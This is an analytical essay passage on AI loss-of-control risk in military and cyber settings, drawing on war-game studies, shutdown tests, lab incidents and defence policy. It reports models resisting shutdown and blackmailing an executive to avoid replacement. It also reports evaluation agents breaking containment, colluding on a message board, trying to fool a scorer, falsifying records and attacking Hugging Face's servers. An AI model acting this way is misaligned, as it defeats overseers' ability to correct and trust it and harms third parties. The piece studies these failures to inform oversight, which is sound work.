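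By his count, 95 per cent of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike, usually on a military target. That figure may be too high, because he appears to count every action from the first limited strike upwards, and two of the higher options are only threats. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one.

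All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulates accidents, which can raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other. Across the tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

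Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour. In 12 games the players knew that the side holding more territory on a certain turn would win, while the other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
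| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 typically escalated to threatening enemy cities when games had a deadline, but without one it usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents took advantage. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright. A test without deadlines would have given a misleading picture of GPT-5.2. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and several of the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes.

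The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at nuclear levels it usually did more than it had announced. The models were deceiving enemies in a game that allowed it, so this does not show that a model would deceive its own operators.

### How the rules and the wording shape the outcome

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that acts at the higher level gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. If one side launches a full conventional assault (valued at 80), the other loses more ground by proposing a ceasefire (−15) than by returning to its starting positions (0). A concession may save some forces but brings little other benefit, so the rules may explain much of the models' refusal to concede.

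Another rule makes nuclear use more attractive. Until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, a strategic nuclear threat counts as 350 instead of 850. The threat exceeds the same conventional assault by 270 before the first nuclear strike and by 770 afterwards, so it gains nearly three times as much territory after the strike. The models were never given these numbers, but they received the result of every turn and could adjust to it.

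A deadline adds a reason to gamble. A player who is behind on the last turn loses whether the final gap is small or enormous, so a desperate attack can't make its result in the game any worse. Every game also had a winner, including those with an all-out nuclear attack. A game that can still be won after a capital is destroyed has the flaw that worried Wiener, because a player can win on points while sacrificing the country.

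The briefings also encouraged escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which both players were told that the side striking first would probably survive and the side hesitating faced "total annihilation". A person who believed the briefing might have done the same, so the episode is poor evidence that Gemini is unusually reckless.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. In the Hoover game, the president gave the players three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without these priorities. Adding them made GPT-3.5 fire on the Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because it treated the first priority as a reason to shoot. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose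 the option of holding fire unless fired upon.

Even the neutral scenario in the 2024 experiment was not entirely peaceful, because its descriptions gave some nations the goal of changing the world order. Rivera and colleagues tested variations in their prompts but call that analysis limited, and say specific prompts could have made the models more or less likely to escalate.

Payne's best reply to this criticism is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear use. The rules and wording cannot explain that difference, so the models' training must matter too.

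Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may learn to escalate from what people have written about war, because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they end. They have not tested this idea. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because computer models that were not trained on text did something similar. A 2021 study by J. R. Emery, which both Rivera and Lamparth cite, found that early war games with heavy computer automation led to more nuclear use than games between people.

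The effect of later training is easier to see. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base took about 20 nuclear actions per simulation, while GPT-4 took none. Developers can evidently train a model to be more restrained, but someone with access to it may be able to undo that training. Payne suspects that similar training explains GPT-5.2's caution but notes that an outsider cannot prove it.

Players may use nuclear weapons more readily in a war game because nobody dies. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but that does not establish that the models treated the situation as real. Human players also know they are in a game, so comparing experts with models in the same game is more informative than counting simulated nuclear strikes.

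### Advice can matter without command

One objection is that no government plans to put a chatbot in charge of its army. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Rivera and colleagues consider an advisory role more likely than an independent one. If a person makes every decision, a model that tends to escalate can only recommend it.

Suggestions can still shape what a government does. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Defense Department was already testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Officers with too much information and too little time may come to accept a model's proposals with little thought, and those proposals would in effect become the decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted their computer in much the same way.

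A model's advice can also limit which options a leader considers. If a president's staff asked a model for four ways to respond to a blockade, and it behaved like the models in Payne's tournament, all four might involve force or threats. The president could reject them all, but someone would have to think of a concession without the model's help.

None of the three experiments with models tested this. They let models decide alone or compared them with people who played separately. A better test would randomly assign human teams to play with or without a model's advice, then compare their decisions. Researchers already use random assignment in such games. For *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, experienced national security professionals played through simulated crises in early 2023 with different information about how much a rival power relied on AI.

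AI advice might also make people more careful. Lamparth and colleagues point out that cheap simulations would let governments test more ways to deter an enemy or avoid unintended escalation. An adviser that reminded a frightened president that waiting was an option would be useful, and the models in the Hoover game favoured holding fire unless fired upon. Whether an AI adviser raises or lowers the danger probably depends on the model, its instructions and how much time its users have to disagree with it.

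### Why a game cannot supply a probability

A war game can show that a sequence of events is possible under its rules. RAND's game is a counterexample, though an artificial one, to the claim that officers would never let fast machines draw them into a larger conflict. Players also used autonomy settings as signals, which suggests a specific cause of escalation that planners can look for.

Nobody can calculate the chance of a real disaster from the share of games that ended badly. The chance that an AI system will help start a nuclear war depends on how often serious crises occur, how much governments rely on such systems, and what the systems and the people around them do under pressure. A war game tests only the last of these, in a crisis its designers choose. They have good reason to choose a dangerous one, since they learn little from a game in which nothing happens.

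The sample is small, even for drawing conclusions about the games themselves. Gemini chose all-out war in one of its 14 games, or about 7 per cent. If those games were a random sample of identical ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.2 to 34 per cent. Payne used seven scenarios, however, so the games were not identical. More games would narrow the range, but only for those models under those rules.

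A war game can be useful for testing a safeguard even when no one knows how likely the crisis is. Breaking Defense (2024) describes an exercise that Schneider developed with Shugart, a retired US submarine commander. Shugart had worked out several confidence-building measures for the United States and China, from an American statement on new norms to extensive negotiations. Experts then played through a crisis in the South China Sea in which both countries had large fleets of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. If players in such an exercise find a way for two fleets to start shooting while both sides obey a proposed agreement, diplomats can fix the wording.

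## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

AI agents on computer networks can carry out attacks that language models in war games can only describe, so cyber operations offer evidence on both claims that war games cannot. Software already attacks and defends networks without waiting for people. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) reports that two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. Unlike those programs, AI agents can adapt to what they find, and companies now use them for ordinary work.

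### Contests between machines

DARPA held the first public hacking contest between machines on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. For more than eight hours, their systems had to find and repair flaws in software that none of them had seen. They had seconds to make repairs that usually take people months (DARPA, 2016). They also had to find weaknesses in their opponents' software before the opponents repaired them.

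The winning system, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. It crashed more than halfway through the contest but still won because it had led for most of it, as Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. The organisers of a hacking tournament for people then invited Mayhem to play. Machines could fight each other very quickly in 2016, but Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager in charge of the contest, said that any result except last place against skilled people would be shocking.

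DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran for two years and ended in August 2025. It used realistic software, but competitors no longer attacked each other. Teams earned points for finding, proving and repairing flaws in open-source programs, and the rules forbade human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

In the final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 86 per cent of the planted flaws (54) and repaired 68 per cent (43), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Teams submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

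The first contest supports the idea that software can fight software, and the second suggests that defense is becoming fast and cheap. Both are poor evidence about whether people can control such systems, because no system in either contest had to choose between raising its score and obeying an order.

### Tests of shutdown and conflicting goals

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested that choice directly in 2025. In the set-up described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next question would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

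The highest resistance rate Palisade reported for any model was 97 per cent. Some models, including versions of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with the shutdown script even when told to leave it alone. Resistance varied greatly with how clearly the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown and whether they hinted at its survival. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, although developers' instructions are supposed to carry more weight.

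One explanation is that the model is confused by having two instructions, to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown, and may treat the first as more important. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it plainly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. If a clearer instruction is enough to stop the resistance, there is little reason to think the model has a lasting aim of staying switched on.

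*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the modest claim that some systems sometimes resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to catastrophe. A model finishing a quiz against orders is weak evidence for the stronger claim.

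However, a battery that keeps firing because its software ranks two orders wrongly is as dangerous while it fires as one that defies its crew on purpose. The cause matters afterwards, because engineers can fix a confusing order more easily than a misspecified objective.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a harsher set of tests in 2025 on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model managing a fictional company's email found out that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to take such harmful actions. These included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios,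 actions that could have led to someone's death.

Confusion is a less convincing explanation here, because the models wrote out the advantages of blackmail before attempting it. Anthropic says the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". Direct instructions against such behaviour made blackmail much rarer but did not end it.

A better objection is that the scenario was artificial. It gave the model a threat, a secret and few other ways to protect its position, a combination that rarely occurs in an office. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. This comparison undermines the idea that models behave badly only because they recognise a test, but it does not prove that the model would blackmail a real executive, because the runs may have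 differed in other ways.

Anthropic added in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use. The incidents of 2026 also began in tests but had real victims.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it, retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had also switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

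Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not pass them as intended looked for other ways to pass. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

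Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had concluded from a published paper that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had apparently never put in place.

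As part of this effort, agents found leaked login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked the company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

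In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Others joined, reasoning that the information would help the whole group. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. One agent coordinated the others and sent them hundreds of assignments.

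Testing a single model tells its developer less when agents run on this scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction used the board. Suppose there were 20,000, and each had one chance in 10,000 of starting a message board by itself. A test of 100 separate agents would miss this behaviour 99 times out of 100. But the chance that at least one of the 20,000 would start a board is 86 per cent, and one is enough if the others will join. Of 533 agents that had been on the real board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

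### How people regained control

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals or failed to act on them. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed at about this time |
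| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Investigated, but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

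Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI tools first flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen login details. They then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran a freely available model on its own computers.

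Luck may have helped too. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

OpenAI then had to find everything the agents had left behind. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where they had exchanged messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the experimental model, but on 29 July it found another one running. All these versions were on OpenAI's own computers. By Chin and colleagues' definition of control, OpenAI still had a means of intervention, because it could switch off any agent it knew about, but its sensing was poor.

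### What kind of failure this was

Of the four kinds of loss of control, the Hugging Face attack is closest to a system acting against its own side. The agents got round their operators' restrictions to try to pass a test, and they also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. Investigators found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' records they examined, although the falsified entries they noticed were all small tests.

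The patrol-boat example raised the question of whether better information would have prevented the harm. Here, it fairly clearly would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated, and more successfully. If they had known that nobody was checking how they got the flag, they would have had no reason to attack and could simply have submitted the answer they were not supposed to have.

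Early accounts were more favorable to the agents. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, but the investigators' later reading of the agents' reasoning makes that hard to maintain. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His point is sound, but it only rules out malice.

The incident was still far from a revolt, though one of the investigators called it a "major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The agents aimed their deception at an automatic scorer, and both OpenAI and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people. The agents also didn't have to want power or survival to act as they did. A reader of the blog offered the simpler explanation that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may all be useful to a system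 that tries very hard to finish a task. That is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it makes the incident the best evidence so far for that part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about this case, but most of what they know depends on OpenAI. The investigators spent six days on its premises, examined a period that OpenAI had defined, and let it remove confidential details, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They had about 1,300 very long records to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. The main findings are probably sound because the messages survive, but the exact percentages are less certain.

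### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own "capture the flag" exercises, tests in which its models attack practice systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that a Claude model reached the internet in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (Tolomia, 2026) says that the test environment, which an outside partner helped to run, was mistakenly connected to the internet.

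This looks more like error. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. They were doing roughly what the exercise required, but to the wrong targets. Better information might well have prevented the harm, as it would have for the Patriot crew that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile.

People regained control quickly once they started checking. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended its cyber tests the same day and found all three breaches by 24 July. But the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

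Anthropic found the three cases among more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The rate could be much higher among runs with a working internet connection, the only ones that could go wrong in this way.

Other incidents that summer involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular. OpenAI said these were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. If so, the failures of containment were not limited to one badly designed test.

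### Could anyone recall a military cyber agent?

A year before these incidents, Dubber and Lazar argued that a military version, an autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a state, could cause a catastrophe. Unlike a rogue tank or drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, such an agent could copy itself and keep going.

Security analysts commonly divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's purpose. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar judged that AI tools could already perform the first six almost independently, but were weaker at the last, in which the agent decides for itself what to do inside a messy, unfamiliar network. The Hugging Face attack leaves little doubt that agents can now do this too. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to holding high-level access across several groups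 of computers, with nobody directing them. They did have a leading AI company's computing power, which many states lack.

Dubber and Lazar also considered the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile because they misread unusual situations. The agents of 2026 did misread theirs. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist, and Anthropic's attacked real companies in what they treated as an exercise. In both cases the mistake helped cause the break-in.

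States already threaten each other's electricity, water and fuel supplies, so Dubber and Lazar expect them to aim cyber agents at these targets. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government, a digital version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Competition would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly. The 2026 incidents cannot confirm any of this, because the agents were seeking test results and no government sent them. They do show that a company with strong reasons to be careful restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise.

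The claim that such an agent would be hard to recall rests on its ability to spread copies, or pieces of itself, across computers in many countries. Its owner could never be sure of having found them all, and the surviving pieces could rebuild the rest. Dubber and Lazar concede that a large model split across slow connections would run badly, but they think a rich state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

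The evidence for this step is mixed. OpenAI's agents stored tools and stolen data on outside services, but they were far from living independently on the internet. The models ran on OpenAI's machines, and stopping them there ended the incident. But on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. And when OpenAI blocked one route to the internet in early July, agents found a new one within days, which matters because an agent that can find new flaws is less likely to run out of usable attacks.

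Dubber and Lazar expect such agents to escape notice because many networks are poorly monitored. The Anthropic case supports this, since two victims were unaware of the intrusions, and so does OpenAI's delay in noticing. Hugging Face is a counterexample because it detected the intruders within days, but a company that works with AI is better prepared than most water utilities.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from a break-in to a catastrophe. The agents of 2026 stole data and login details, but nobody lost power or water. To attack a power station, an agent would have to get past different equipment and the people who run it. Dubber and Lazar's own remedies depend on such barriers working. They want operators to divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls and store important records on paper. They have less faith in a ban, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy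 to deny and almost impossible to inspect. There is now good evidence of agents breaking into networks against their owners' wishes, some evidence of agents that are hard to clean up after, and little evidence of an agent that no owner could stop.

### What carries over to weapons

None of these agents controlled a weapon, and most weapons could not do what the agents did. The incidents matter most for the general-purpose AI models that some armed forces have begun using to plan operations, sort intelligence or attack networks.

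Those models could behave the same way in war, where some tasks are impossible. Suppose an army tells an agent to confirm the destruction of a missile launcher before a deadline, but the only drone that could photograph the site has crashed. An agent trained to persist might search allied networks that it has no permission to enter, or use an old picture to report confidently that the launcher was destroyed. The false report is more worrying, because a commander might send troops past a launcher that still works.

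The civilian safeguards look effective, but the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which produced it after the incident, when it knew what to look for. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software it uses in its public products cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

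An army might not get the full benefit even if the figures are right. OpenAI had removed its safeguards to measure how well the models could attack. A military cyber unit would also want a model that does not refuse to attack, so its agents could resemble the ones in ExploitGym more than the public version of ChatGPT. The unit could still keep the monitoring and the instructions to stay within bounds, which do not depend on refusals, if commanders accept the delay when an alert stops an operation.

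Shutting an agent down would also be harder in war. OpenAI's agents ran in data centres it controlled, and its engineers could take days to investigate. An army that had placed an agent on captured computers inside an enemy's network might have to send the order to stop through connections the enemy was trying to cut.

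## What governments, militaries and experts conclude

Governments and armies publish little about how often their automated weapons fail, but they do publish rules and take positions in negotiations. These are indirect evidence of how seriously informed people take loss of control. They may also reflect self-interest, since a defence ministry wants freedom to use its weapons, and a company that sells AI wants both military contracts and a reputation for safety. A position is therefore most convincing when it goes against its holder's interests.

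### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States first issued a policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The updated version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might meet that standard by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

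Before a weapon enters service, testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. The tests must include a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and software changes can require new tests. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something nobody wanted.

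Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. Many automatic air defences fit this description, so weapons much like the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 can skip the strictest review, although the testing rules still apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when a military need is urgent.

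The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It aims to reduce this risk to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never firing. Its requirements bear on the four kinds of loss of control to very different degrees:

| Kind of loss of control | Most relevant requirements |
|---|---|
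| Error | Realistic tests, clear displays, trained operators |
| Takeover by an enemy | Protection against tampering, hacking and false signals |
| Runaway interaction | Limits on the time and area of an attack, tests for emergent behaviour |
| Acting against its own side | The ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour |

The directive sets detailed rules for the first two. For the fourth, it relies mainly on a general principle that the department adopted for all its AI in 2020. This suggests that officials worried most about failures that armies had already seen.

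The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons. It would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or a model that only writes intelligence summaries.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required yearly reviews after that. There was no sign of a published replacement by late November, although the department could have issued one without making it public.

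The memorandum says AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". That covers two parts of Chin and colleagues' control loop, sensing and intervention. But the definition does not require the correction to come in time, which is the hard part when a weapon can empty its magazine in seconds. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is more relevant to the problem of a misspecified objective.

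The same document calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without saying which barriers are unnecessary. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed revision could cause friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also suggested that an enemy might trigger such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the United States had fielded too soon, so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. His letter expresses fears of error and of enemy takeover of weapons, but does not mention weapons that pursue goals of their own.

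Some in Congress want to write part of the directive into law, which would make it harder for a president to weaken. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Even confidential reports would help fill one of the worst gaps in the evidence, the lack of a reliable accident rate. But NOTUS notes that the bill also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them.

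### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 in dispute over limits on the use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In late 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

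Its chief executive publicly defended the decision on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

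Amodei argued that Claude could make errors, not that it would turn on its operators. He gave no figures for how often it would choose a wrong target.

The Pentagon argued mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local American news outlet. If Parnell was describing firm policy, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about whether a supplier could write that limit into a contract.

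Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made the department's best practical point. He told the court that in December 2025 the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander with missiles 50 seconds away would not have time to make that call.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March. In a memo supporting the decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be using "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The risk he described resembles an enemy taking over a system, except that the supplier would be the one in control.

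The evidence did not support that fear. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. But the same facts show that Anthropic's safeguard was weak, because the company could not see how the department used Claude and so could neither detect nor stop a forbidden use.

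The court also listed as undisputed that language models can behave in ways that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. The risk is higher when a model acts with little or no supervision. The claim is modest, but it is unusual for a weapons buyer and its supplier to both leave it unchallenged in the same case.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it believed its warning, because refusing put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million and its business with other government contractors. The company also gains from a reputation for caution, so its motives were probably mixed. The warning later gained some support when the company discovered in July that Claude models had attacked three real companies by mistake.

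### What the courts decided

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. But Hegseth had issued a second designation under a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that one by two votes to one on 25 September.

The second law did not require proof of bad intentions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, which could get people killed. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. At the hearing in May, one judge had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another had called it "a fundamental black box",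 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic and the appeals court both treated unpredictability as a reason for caution, but Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the court accepted the government's fear that Claude would refuse to help. A refusal can lead to deaths, but it isn't loss of control in the sense used here, because no weapon uses force that its operators did not intend.

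The evidence of refusals was also thin. Part of it was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, apparently in a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court also discussed. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which had more restrictions than the national security version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

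On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a blacklisting (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

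The judges will decide whether the government may exclude a supplier and how it must do so. Their ruling will not settle whether language models are reliable enough for weapons. A final defeat for Anthropic would still matter for control, because it would give other AI companies a reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. At the treaty's latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree on whether it should be legally binding, and the group will make a recommendation on that too.

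Nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order, according to a Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate for such negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

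The American position is consistent with the order the government had given its armed forces in June to adopt AI faster, and with the country's lead in many of the technologies a treaty would restrict. It is weak evidence that American officials consider autonomous weapons safe. A state can worry about losing control of its own weapons and still not want a treaty, especially if it thinks its rivals would cheat without being caught. The Pentagon's directive shows that American officials do worry about some kinds of failure.

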